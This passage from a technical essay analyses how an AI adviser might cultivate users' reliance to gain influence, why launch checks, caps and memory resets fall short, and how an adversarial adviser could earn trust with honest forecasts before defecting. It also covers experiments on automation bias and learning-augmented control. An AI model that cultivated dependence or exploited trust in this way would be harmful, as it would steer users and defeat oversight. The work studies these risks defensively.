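The incentive changes abruptly, but the amount of influence at stake rises gradually as sessions get longer. In the 16-round session, the optimal adviser sends one cultivating message, which adds 0.002 to a total score of about 11 and raises ε to 0.01. A training process could easily miss so small a gain. In a 50-round session, the same formulas give 27 cultivating messages and an ε of about 0.24.

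The example also depends heavily on reliance never fading. If users lost 10% of their reliance each round, γ* would be 0.1/(0.01 + 0.09) = 1, and no amount of patience would make cultivating reliance worthwhile. Oberman assumes that reliance fades only between sessions, which seems reasonable within a conversation but less so for someone who consults an assistant once a month.

### Launch checks, caps and resets

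Suppose a tester measures ε at launch, finds 0.01, and certifies that no message can shift the user's behaviour by more than 1%. The certificate is correct at launch but becomes false if ε later reaches 0.47, because a single message can then shift behaviour by up to 47%.

Oberman's formal version of this safeguard also requires every message to shift behaviour by no more than the current ε. Every possible message meets this requirement, because the user complies with probability ε and no wording can shift her behaviour by more than that within the round. The paper proves that, for any limit on the loss short of losing everything, the optimal adviser will exceed that limit at some discount factor close enough to 1, whatever value below 1 the tester certified. Stricter inspection of single messages wouldn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending only what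 the user already intended.

This argument shows that a one-time check is inadequate, but not that measurement in general is. A tester who repeated the trial every month and compared each result with the original 0.01 would see the growth and could act on it. Oberman leaves protocols that adapt in this way outside the paper's scope.

A cap, in Oberman's sense, keeps ε at or below some level ε̄ whatever happens in the conversations. A person's habits have no equivalent of the mechanical stop on the tank's valve, so an organisation would have to limit her exposure to the advice. It could withhold the advice on a randomly chosen 95% of decisions, which keeps ε at or below 0.05 but discards good advice along with bad. Oberman adds that the people who maintain a cap may rely on AI systems, so the cap may not stay independent of those systems' influence.

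With a cap in place, a person who keeps to her own best plan loses at most

ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

in total, when each round is worth at most 1 to her. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the adviser gets a new chance to misdirect her every round. The other appears because one misdirection could spoil all the rounds that follow. At γ = 0.95 each factor is 20, so a cap of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.01 × 20 × 20 = 4, out of a possible 20. A cap of 0.05 gives a limit of 20, which is no protection at all.

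How far the actual loss falls below this limit depends on whether mistakes last. In Oberman's worked example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. On her own, she would always choose the hard task, but the adviser always recommends the easy one, whether it answers or cultivates. After a bad choice, she loses only that round's value. In a second example, from the paper's supplement, she can enter a bad state worth 0 and never leave it. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for both examples at γ = 0.95, with influence at the cap from the start.

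| Cap on ε | General limit on loss | Loss if mistakes cost one round | Loss if mistakes are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 (everything) | 1 | 9.7 |

The general limit for the smaller cap is fairly close to the true loss when mistakes are permanent, but twenty times too high when each mistake loses a single round. Better mathematics would therefore not improve the limit much for permanent mistakes.

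Longer horizons make the guarantee much weaker. It is informative only if ε̄ is below 1 − γ, so a horizon ten times as long needs a cap one-tenth the size. A person who consults an assistant 20 times a day and cares about a whole year has a horizon of 7,300 rounds. The cap would have to be below roughly 1 in 7,000 to guarantee her anything, and hardly anyone would pay for an assistant with so little effect. A cap that leaves room for growth also preserves the adviser's incentive to cultivate, and no cap reverses steering that has already happened.

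A memory reset can remove the incentive to cultivate by returning ε to a starting level after every τ rounds. If sessions are short enough, up to 15 rounds in the example, an adviser has no time to recover what it loses by cultivating. The reset doesn't limit influence within a session, however. If an adviser cultivates for some other reason and each message has an η of 0.1, 14 messages raise ε from 0 to 0.77.

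Resets also have a practical limitation, because an operator can wipe the software's memory but not the user's habit of relying on it. Oberman's formula allows for a trusting user who starts each session with ε above zero, but it still assumes that each reset returns her to the same starting level. If wiping the chat history doesn't change her habit, ε carries over from one session to the next, and resets don't limit how long the adviser has to gain control.

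### What the results depend on

Several results assume that messages can recommend anything the person could do, including "carry on as you were". In Oberman's counterexample, the adviser can only say "do B", but its score depends on the person doing A. More influence then makes the adviser worse off, so the rule that greater influence never reduces its power fails. The proof that the person can guarantee less and less as ε grows also uses the assumption, but the cap's limit on losses doesn't depend on it. The assumption is reasonable for a language model, which can write any text up to some length.

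In the model, the person can also only comply or do what she would have done anyway. But a driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who uses messages this way can guarantee herself at least as much as someone who cannot, so the limits overstate her loss. It is an open problem whether her guarantee still falls steadily as ε rises.

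A single ε stands for all of a person's reliance, although she may follow driving directions without thinking and check every medical claim. Her average ε could therefore stay under a cap while her ε is near 1 in the one area where mistakes are permanent. Oberman expects the results to hold for other rules in which reliance grows more slowly as it nears its maximum and fades without use, but the proofs cover only the simple rule.

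The person's aims stay fixed too. If an adviser gradually changed what she wants, she could choose freely every time and still end up far from her original goals, and no limit on ε would address that. Her skills also stay fixed, which is unrealistic for the driver in the example. Once she has forgotten the roads, doing what she would have done anyway is worth less to her, and this can happen even if the adviser has no incentive to cause it. A reset would return ε to its old level but not restore her knowledge of the roads.

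Oberman takes α, the approval that reliance adds, as given. If α is zero, cultivating reliance is never worthwhile. Oberman also deliberately leaves accuracy out of the equation for reliance, so that the guarantees hold regardless of the advice's accuracy. But people sometimes stop listening to a source that keeps being wrong, and experiments can test how reliably they do.

### Experiments on following and rejecting advice

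Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told a language model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant.

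The 123 students who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied more on an adviser with a better record. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, and 61% did when it had always been wrong. Another 128 students received no feedback, and they switched about as often for the inaccurate adviser (89%) as for the accurate one (90%). Both groups had been unsure of their answers to the fifth question, so many would have switched by chance. Allowing for chance as Jones and colleagues do, 89% corresponds to an ε of about 0.8.

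In the third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on questions that participants had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The results for feedback show the same pattern.

| How the advice came | Feedback after each question | Switched, adviser previously always right | Switched, adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
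| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People can therefore override bad advice well. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong did not do significantly better than chance. But earned trust can also mislead people. The 67% in the same table gave up a correct answer because a previously reliable source had turned bad. The two rows without feedback in conversation correspond to an ε of very roughly 0.4, half the value for questions on which people were unsure, and a single number for reliance would hide this difference.

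The one-line hints also produced the opposite error. In the first four questions, participants who received feedback accepted only about 30% of the correct hints that contradicted them, and this rate did not rise as the hints kept proving right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study with 240 participants, separates "detrimental adherence" (following wrong advice) from "detrimental overriding" (rejecting correct advice). Reducing ε reduces detrimental adherence but tends to increase detrimental overriding.

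Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers, using 386 people recruited online. Over all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, participants finally chose the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. In first conversations where the two disagreed, before any adviser had a record, the figures were 83% and 50%. Trust generally started high and fell when people saw errors, although in an exploratory comparison a good record raised the models' success from 74% to 90%.

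In Oberman's model, the gain from cultivating is proportional to the independence the user has left. In the worked example, an adviser whose user starts with an ε above 0.474 never cultivates, because it has too little left to gain to justify doing so. A launch check would find the problem in that case if the tester measured ε instead of assuming it starts near zero.

Automation bias can also affect whether people decide at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

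In the first experiment (314 people), participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with 310 people, the rates were 44% and 3%. In an experiment with 853 people that showed the advice automatically, the rates were 35% without the advice and 1% with it. Across the experiments that scored accuracy and had no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI. In one experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

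Small payments helped a little. In an experiment with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with AI access, those who were paid consulted it on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those who weren't, and got 17% right rather than 10%. They still declined only 2% of the questions. In two later experiments, people got a reminder of the payments before every question. AI users then declined 7% or 8% of the questions, while people without AI declined roughly 40%.

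Sensible delegation might still explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had selected questions the AI would fail, and several leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Someone used to a good assistant therefore had reason to expect a good answer. The experiments are strong evidence that AI advice stops people from saying "I don't know", but much weaker evidence that following the advice was unreasonable. They provide little evidence about what happens when the advice is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge is untested.

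People may also welcome advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some decided alone. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed the donations, so liking an adviser is poor evidence of ε. A donation depends on what a person values, and a stranger's arguments may carry less weight there than in a physics puzzle.

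People at work also differ in how much they use advice. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service agents an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions, which the agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant got higher customer ratings on average, and the weakest agents improved most. The best agents used the drafts less and were more sceptical of them, yet their ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the assistant disrupting these agents' routines when they handled several chats at once. If they are right, advice can harm work by taking up attention, and a cap on compliance would not prevent that.

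### Growth over weeks and months

Five conversations in one sitting are too few to test a model about habits. Several longer studies exist, but none measures over months how much people's actions change when the advice changes.

The closest match to the model's flattering messages is a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants discussed personal matters with an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging, or with no AI. People normally preferred to seek advice from friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a single increase than the steady growth in Oberman's equation. The question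 also concerned where people would like to seek advice, and the donation experiment shows that such preferences can differ greatly from behavior.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that participants' agreement with an AI in conversation rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over four weeks, while their independent thinking showed no measurable change. The rise in agreement doesn't establish that the AI gained influence over them. It helped participants do better during the sessions, so they may have agreed more because they had learned that it was usually right.

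Other results are mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised models through daily surveys and found that continued exposure did more than personalisation to make an AI seem competent and close. By contrast, a five-week experiment from 2024 found no measurable rise in self-reported dependency. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) is the longest of these studies, returning to its participants after about a year, but it asked about problematic use and did not test whether they followed advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice. Frequent use might cause that reliance, or people inclined to rely on AI might use it more.

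Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, which writes and runs software for the user. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Growing reliance could explain this pattern, but so could better software or the departure of users who never trusted it, and these causes are hard to separate using usage records.

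A study could separate them by repeating the randomised test on the same people every month for a year, deliberately altering some of the advice on harmless tasks, and estimating ε each month. Keeping the software unchanged would remove one rival explanation, and a planned break of a few weeks would show how quickly reliance fades. The worked example's conclusions depend on that rate, and so far Oberman has only assumed a value for it.

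## How much weight to give advice that may be wrong

Unlike people, whose reliance on advice drifts with habit, software can follow a rule that fixes how far advice moves its decisions. The rule is hard to choose because nobody knows beforehand whether the advice will be good. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 2018 under the name *learning-augmented algorithms*. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results.

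The basic measure is the *competitive ratio*, which is a rule's cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future, taken in the worst case over all possible futures. *Consistency* is the ratio a rule guarantees when the advice is correct, and *robustness* is the ratio it guarantees whatever the advice says. Lower is better for both, so a rule with a robustness of 3 is safer than one with a robustness of 10. *Smoothness* describes how the guarantee worsens as the error in the advice grows. It doesn't replace robustness, because a guarantee can worsen smoothly without any upper limit.

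### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for €1 a day or buy them for €100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. With perfect foresight, she would rent throughout a season shorter than 100 days and buy on the first day of a longer one. Without a forecast, she can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. She pays at most €199 when €100 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.99, and no rule without advice or randomness guarantees a lower ratio.

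Suppose a model forecasts a long season. If she trusts it completely, she buys on day 1, and if the season ends that evening, she has spent €100 instead of €1. She can instead trust the forecast partially by choosing a *hedge parameter* h between 0 and 1 and, after a long forecast, buying on day 100h. A smaller h means more trust, the reverse of a trust weight.

With h = 0.5, she rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total of €149. If the forecast is right, the best possible cost is €100 and her ratio is 1.49. If the season ends on day 50, the best possible cost is €50 and her ratio is 149/50 = 2.98. This is the worst case, because in a shorter season she only rents, which is the cheapest choice, and in a longer one she still pays €149 but the best possible cost is higher than €50.

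For any purchase price B, buying on day k = hB costs k − 1 + B in total. The two ratios are therefore

forecast right: (k − 1 + B)/B = 1 + (k − 1)/B, or about 1 + h

season ends on day k: (k − 1 + B)/k = 1 + (B − 1)/k, or about 1 + 1/h.

| Hedge parameter h | Day of purchase after a long forecast | Ratio if the forecast is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.09 | 10.9 |
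| 0.25 | 25 | 1.24 | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) gives these exact formulas. Under its rule, a skier who gets a short forecast waits until day 100 to buy, so she pays at most €199 in total if the forecast is wrong. An older version of the rule waits until day 200 when h is 0.5, which can bring the total to €299 and saves nothing extra when the forecast is right.

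They also prove that no deterministic rule can improve on the trade-off. Suppose a rule guarantees a ratio of 1.49 when the advice is correct. In a 150-day season with correct advice, it can spend at most €149, so it can't rent throughout and must buy by day 50. If it gets the same advice in a season that ends on the day it buys, its inputs are the same up to that morning, so it still buys, and its ratio is at least 2.98. More detailed advice doesn't help, because the proof holds for advice of any length.

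A skier who picks her purchase day at random can beat every deterministic rule on both measures, on average over her random choices. A deterministic rule may also do much better than the bound on a particular forecast, though none can do so on every forecast. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) design rules that use this fact in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. For example, if the forecast is 110 days and the skier plans to rent for 110 days and buy on day 111, she pays €110 when the forecast is right, a ratio of 1.1. Her worst ratio is 210/100 = 2.1. Both ratios are lower than the 1.49 and 2.98 of the h = 0.5 rule.

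This plan is brittle, however. If the season lasts 111 days instead of 110, she pays €210, so a one-day error nearly doubles her cost. She can mostly fix this by waiting until day 121. Any season of up to 120 days then costs her at most €120, and her worst ratio rises only to 2.2. Li, Christianson and Li make the same kind of correction for a related problem, choosing when to accept an offer in a series to get the best price. They require good performance on every outcome close to the forecast.

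The ordinary rule handles small errors reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues give its guarantee, as a multiple of the minimum cost, as 1 + h + e/((1 − h) × OPT), and never more than 1 + 1/h, where e is the error in days and OPT is the cost with perfect foresight. If the forecast is 100 days, the season lasts 90, and h = 0.5, the guarantee is 1.72 and she pays 149/90, or 1.66 times the minimum.

### Trusting at random

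Suppose the skier hears that the season will be short and tosses a coin to decide whether to trust the forecast. On heads she follows the advice and never buys, and on tails she buys on day 100. If the season lasts 1,000 days, her average cost is half of €1,000 plus half of €199, about six times the minimum, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the season. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that randomly choosing between a safe rule and one whose ratio has no limit leaves the average ratio without a limit.

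A fresh coin toss for each decision can work much better. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that follows each piece of advice blindly with probability τ and otherwise uses an ordinary algorithm. The rule treats advice as the user in Oberman's model does, who complies with probability ε. One of the paper's test problems is caching, where a computer must decide which pages to keep in a small, fast memory. With room for 100 pages and τ = 0.5, the rule guarantees at most 4 times the minimum number of page loads when all the advice is good, and about 21 times when all of it is bad. The ordinary algorithm alone guarantees about 10 times the minimum. Bad caching advice does limited damage at each request, and the next request brings a new toss, whereas the skier must keep the result of her first toss.

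### Forecasts in a control loop

A bad control action also changes the state from which every later action starts. The λ-confident control of Li and colleagues deals with this for linear systems, where the advice is a forecast ŵ of future disturbances. The controller pays a cost xᵀQx at each step for being away from its target and uᵀRu for the effort of its action. It acts by

u(t) = −K x(t) − λ (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ Bᵀ [P ŵ(t) + FᵀP ŵ(t+1) + (Fᵀ)²P ŵ(t+2) + …]

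The first part of the control reacts to the present state, and the rest offsets the forecast disturbances in advance. P measures the future cost of being in a given state, K gives the best reaction when no disturbance is coming, and F = A − BK determines how much of a deviation remains after one step. Because F shrinks deviations, more distant disturbances have less effect on the current control. When the trust weight λ is 1 and the forecast is right, this control is the best possible.

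The case A = B = Q = R = 1 has the same arithmetic as the water tank, with x as the distance in centimetres from the target level and no limits on the valve. P then solves P² = P + 1, so it is about 1.618, the golden ratio. K is 0.618, F is 0.382, and the formula becomes

u(t) = −0.618 × [x(t) + λ(ŵ(t) + 0.382 ŵ(t+1) + 0.146 ŵ(t+2) + …)].

Suppose the tank is at its target and the model forecasts that rain will add 10 cm in the next minute and then stop. At λ = 0.5 the controller drains 3.09 cm. If the rain comes, the level ends up 6.91 cm too high, and the controller brings it down over the following minutes. The total cost is 3.09² + 1.618 × 6.91² = 86.8, compared with 61.8 for a controller given the exact rainfall in advance.

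In this example, the extra cost compared with perfect foresight is (λŵ − w)², the squared gap between the weighted forecast and what happened. The table compares the forecast of +10 with two outcomes, one where it is right and one where the town suddenly draws 10 cm out of the tank.

| Trust weight λ | Cost if +10 arrives | Ratio | Cost if −10 arrives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161.8 | 2.6 | 161.8 | 2.6 |
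| 0.5 | 86.8 | 1.4 | 286.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 61.8 | 1.0 | 461.8 | 7.5 |

Moving from no trust to full trust saves 100 when the forecast is right and loses 300 when it is reversed. Full trust is therefore better than no trust on average only if more than three quarters of such forecasts are right.

Li and colleagues' general guarantee is

ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ × min{ λ²E/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }

where E is the accumulated forecast error, W is the accumulated size of the forecasts, and H and C depend only on the system. With perfect forecasts E is 0, and what remains of the first expression, (1 − λ)²/C, is the price of holding back trust. The second expression doesn't contain the error at all, but it grows with W. If the model forecasts 100 cm of rain and 10 cm arrives, a controller with λ = 0.5 pays an extra (50 − 10)² = 1,600, about 27 times the minimum in total. Li and colleagues assume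 that forecasts stay below some fixed size. Without that assumption, a trust weight scales down the authority of advice but places no cap on it, because a source can make up for a weight of 0.5 by doubling its forecasts.

### Learning the weight from experience

A designer who doesn't know how good the forecasts are can have the controller measure their error as it runs. Li and colleagues begin with a rule that follows the forecasts completely until the accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores them. With a low enough threshold, this rule has perfect consistency and nearly the best possible robustness, but it is almost useless because the first small error makes the controller ignore all later forecasts. They use it to show that a rule can have excellent guarantees for the best and worst forecasts and still be of little use for most real ones, which fall in between.

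Their *self-tuning* version recalculates λ at every step, choosing the weight that would have worked best so far. For isolated surges that the model forecasts one minute ahead, the calculation reduces to

λ = (sum of ŵ × w over past surges) / (sum of ŵ² over past surges).

This weight is the multiplier that would have made the past forecasts best fit the actual rainfall. It is 1 if the forecasts were always right, 0.5 if they were always double the actual amount, and close to 0 if they were unrelated to it.

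The guarantee becomes

ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ × E/(OPT + C × E) + a term for variation.

The middle term levels off at 2‖H‖/C however large the error becomes, so the designer no longer needs to guess λ. The variation term grows with the square of how much the disturbances and forecasts late in the run differ from those early on. It is small when the rain and the model's forecasts both change gradually, because past data then predict the best weight reasonably well. Li and colleagues also assume that the calculated weight stays between 0 and 1.

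A patient adversary would exploit the assumption that the past is a fair guide, by giving good advice until λ is high and then giving bad advice. In the tank, suppose λ starts at 1 and the model correctly forecasts 20 surges of 10 cm, then reverses the sign of every later forecast. The first reversed forecast adds 400 to the cost, compared with 100 for a controller that ignores the model. λ then falls to 19/21, or about 0.90, and reaches 0 after 20 reversed forecasts. Altogether, the bad forecasts add about 2,150 more to the cost than ignoring the model would have, but the good ones had saved 2,000, so the adversary's net gain is only about 150.

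An adversarial model does far more damage if it builds trust by forecasting small surges correctly and then gets a large one wrong. Twenty correct forecasts of 1 cm surges lower the controller's cost by only 1 each. If the model then forecasts +10 and −10 arrives, the error adds 300 to the cost, compared with the 20 saved earlier. The controller's next weight is 0, but by then the storm has passed. The adversary doesn't need to control the weather, because it can forecast honestly until a storm comes. The variation term is large for such a sequence, so Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the attack and provides little information about how much it can add to the cost.

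Their experiments don't test this weakness. The researchers simulated a robot following a cloud-shaped path, a charging station for electric cars and a pole balanced on a moving cart. In the first two, the self-tuning controller did nearly as well as the best fixed weight chosen in hindsight. They reported the worst of several runs, but the forecast errors were random, so even large ones weren't timed to occur when trust was highest.

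Dallot and colleagues warn that estimating a source's reliability and then relying on the estimate fails if the source's accuracy changes partway through. For a fixed τ, their own guarantees hold over every stretch of decisions as well as the whole run. Because τ is fixed, an adversary gains nothing from a long honest period, but an excellent source never gains more influence either. Dallot and colleagues suggest that a separate monitor could adjust τ when accuracy changes, but an adversary could fool a monitor that relies on past accuracy, just as it could fool the self-tuning controller.

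*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removes the variation term by adjusting λ in small steps, each in the direction that would have reduced past errors. The accumulated error beyond that of the best fixed weight then grows at most with the square root of the run's length, so a run 100 times as long allows about 10 times as much excess error. This bound also scales with the square of the range allowed for forecasts and disturbances, which limits the harm from a single bad forecast after a series of good ones. An adversary can still give good advice to gain influence and then give bad advice, but the total excess error it can cause is now limited even if the change is abrupt.

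The method is slow to detect bad forecasts when they reach far ahead. If each forecast covers the next 10 minutes, the controller can't fully score it until those 10 minutes have passed, and it may follow several more bad forecasts in the meantime.

### When averaging two good policies fails

*Certifying Black-Box Policies with Stability for Nonlinear Control* shows that a weighted average of a learned policy and a model-based one can make a nonlinear system unstable, even if each policy would stabilise it alone. Partial trust in the advice can therefore be less safe than full trust, even when both the advice and the fallback are sound.

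Averaging two stable policies can produce an unstable one, even in a simple linear system. Suppose the state consists of two errors, a and b, and the controller can set both to any values at each step. One policy replaces (a, b) with (4b, 0), and another replaces it with (0, 4a). Neither is a sensible way to control such a simple system, but both are stable, because each brings both errors to zero in two steps. Their equal average replaces (a, b) with (2b, 2a), and then with (4a, 4b) after another step, so the errors quadruple every two steps.

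With weight λ on one policy and 1 − λ on the other, the errors change by a factor of 16λ(1 − λ) every two steps, so they grow for any λ between about 0.07 and 0.93. A designer who somewhat distrusts both policies and averages them gets a worse result than from following either one. Each policy works because it sets to zero the one error that its next action depends on, but the average never sets either error to zero.

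The 2021 controller avoids this because its two extremes react to the present state in the same way, through −Kx, and differ only in how they use the forecast. Changing λ therefore affects how well the controller prepares the tank for rain, but not how fast errors shrink. If a learned policy also reacts to the state, changing λ can affect both.

Li's 2025 method extends the safer arrangement to nonlinear systems with constraints. It averages the learned forecast with an ordinary one and gives the result to a single *model predictive controller*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Li's proofs assume that a small change in the forecast or the state makes only a small change in the plan, and that the effect fades over time. If so, the controller's cost ratio stays bounded even though λ changes from step to step. This answers the negative result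 when the advice is a forecast, but the method doesn't apply to a black-box model that supplies only actions, because there is no forecast to average.

*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) is about a large battery on an electricity grid. Each charge and discharge earns money but wears the battery out, and the advice is an estimate of how much future revenue that wear will cost. Some of the operator's choices, such as whether to enter a particular market, are yes or no, so averaging two actions may not be possible. The paper's algorithm instead picks the most cautious action that still keeps total revenue within a chosen factor of what following the advice would earn. With a factor of 1.1, an operator who would have earned €11 million by following the advice is guaranteed at least €10 million.

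This guarantee protects the operator from wasting good advice, but is worth little when the advice would have earned almost nothing. The algorithm also gives some protection against bad advice, though less than an algorithm that ignores the advice. The analysis mostly avoids the battery's short-term memory, because each decision covers at least a day and the simplest fair comparison of two algorithms assumes that the battery starts every day at about the same charge. Umenberger and Rasmussen's paper therefore offers an alternative to averaging in one application, but doesn't establish when averaging is stable.

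### Judging one piece of advice at a time

A controller that learns its trust weight has to measure how wrong each forecast was. Advice from a language model is usually text, and Zhao and colleagues point out that text has no standard measure of error, so guarantees that depend on the error don't carry over to it without further work. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error and can pay to ask a language model what to do next. The system converts the model's text into one proposed action and then judges that action.

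Before asking for advice, the program estimates how much an answer would improve its result, subtracts a margin for error called the radius, and asks only if the remainder is at least the price of asking. After receiving an answer, it applies a *certificate*, which requires the lowest plausible value of the advised action to be within a set tolerance of the highest plausible value of any action. If the true values lie within these ranges, following certified advice loses at most the tolerance compared with the best action.

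For example, let the tolerance be 0.2. If the program estimates that the advised action is worth between 0.6 and 0.7, and that no action is worth more than 0.75, the advice passes because 0.6 is above 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. If the estimate for the advised action is instead between 0.3 and 0.9, the same advice fails. The certificate is therefore strictest early in learning, when advice would help the program most. But it doesn't use the adviser's record, so a patient adversary can't get a bad action accepted by giving good advice first.

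Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the answers to test the certificate. The program carried out every corrupted answer without the certificate and about 47% of them with it. But with the certificate it also carried out only about 65% of the correct answers, so most of the protection comes from following less advice of any kind. At these rates, if half the answers are wrong, about 42% of the ones the program carries out are still wrong. With half the answers corrupted, switching the certificate off raised the program's score by 0.022 on one task, which is at the edge of statistical noise, and by 0.026 on another. Rejecting a third of the correct answers therefore did at least as much harm as rejecting half of the corrupted ones prevented.

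The method for deciding when to ask for advice worked better, though perhaps for a simpler reason than the design suggests. The tests used two small grid-world games and language models of two sizes as advisers. The scores below are from tests with the smaller adviser.

| How the program used advice | Score, first game | Calls | Score, second game | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
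| Always asked and followed | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Asked when the estimated value was high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always following the adviser was worse than never asking. Asking selectively beat both in the first game, but was not measurably different from never asking in the second. The program did about as well when it had to use the same number of calls early on as when it used the estimates to decide when to ask. So the gain seems to come from asking rarely and early, and there is little evidence that the program could identify when asking would help.

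The version with a mathematical guarantee never asked anything, because the theorem requires a radius of about 2.14, more than any answer could be worth in these games. The program that produced the scores in the table used a radius of roughly 0.002, which the researchers fitted to past errors. That radius covered about 97% of errors overall, but only about 47% in the cases that mattered, where the program expected a benefit from asking. A separate fit for those cases raised coverage to 85%, still below the 90% target.

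The radius is wide mainly because there are too few samples, and it shrinks only with the square root of their number. In the first game, the program stopped requesting answers when the penalty for asking reached 0.05, which suggests that answers were worth less than that. Reducing the radius to 0.05 would take about 1,800 times as many samples. The samples came from copying the game and playing both branches, which is impossible for most real systems.

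### A low cost does not mean a safe state

Even a perfect guarantee about the cost ratio does not ensure that a tank's pipes stay full. Suppose the pipes run dry when the level falls 12 cm below its target. In the earlier example, with a forecast of +10 and an actual change of −10, a controller that ignores the forecast lets the level fall by 10 cm. One with a weight of 0.5 lets it fall by 13.1 cm, and one with full trust by 16.2 cm. The last two controllers run the pipes dry, although their cost ratios are finite.

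Over a longer run, the accident barely affects the ratio. If the model correctly forecasts 1,000 surges of 10 cm and forecasts one in the wrong direction, the total cost under full trust is about 0.6% higher than with perfect foresight. An owner who saw only that figure would probably give the model more authority.

A ratio of exactly 1 isn't enough either. If the town is about to draw 35 cm, a controller with perfect foresight adds 21.6 cm beforehand and lets the level drop by 13.4 cm, because the cost formula weighs the effort of pumping against the deviation. The formula has no term for the 12 cm mark. The owner could add a heavy penalty beyond it, but a ratio limits only the total cost, so a controller could still incur the penalty once and offset it elsewhere.

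Li's 2025 method does keep the system within its constraints for any sequence of trust weights, but it assumes that some action always keeps the state within its limits, and that any action that looks safe under one possible disturbance is safe under all of them. The tank fails the second condition, because draining 6 cm looks safe when the forecast is +10 cm but runs the pipes dry if the disturbance is −10 cm. With disturbances of up to 10 cm and a limit of 12 cm either way, the controller could safely change the level of a tank at its target by at most 2 cm a minute. The designer or a safety filter would have to impose that restriction, since no choice of λ produces it.

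## Limits on the size and duration of what advice can do

The simplest such restriction is a *cap*, a fixed limit on the size of an input, whatever the advice. With a cap of 2 cm a minute on the tank's valve, advice of +1 goes through unchanged, and advice of +6 or +600 becomes +2. Unlike a trust weight, a cap limits the input however much a source exaggerates, and the designer doesn't need to know how good the advice is. But anyone who can tamper with the advice must be unable to change the cap, which is one reason to use a mechanical stop on the valve.

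### From a cap to a reachable set

A cap on an input bounds the state only for a given length of time. With the pump idle, the valve's 6 cm a minute can add up to 360 cm in an hour, because the tank does not return to its old level on its own.

Many systems do settle by themselves. Suppose the tank has an outlet that removes a fifth of any deviation each minute, so that

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + v(t).

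Constant advice of +6 then raises the level to 6 cm, 10.8 cm and 14.6 cm above its resting point, but never past 30 cm, where the outlet removes as much as the valve adds. The cap therefore keeps the level within 30 cm of its resting point, however long the advice continues. To keep the level within 12 cm, a designer must cap the valve at a fifth of 12, or 2.4 cm a minute. If deviations grew on their own, no cap above zero would bound the level.

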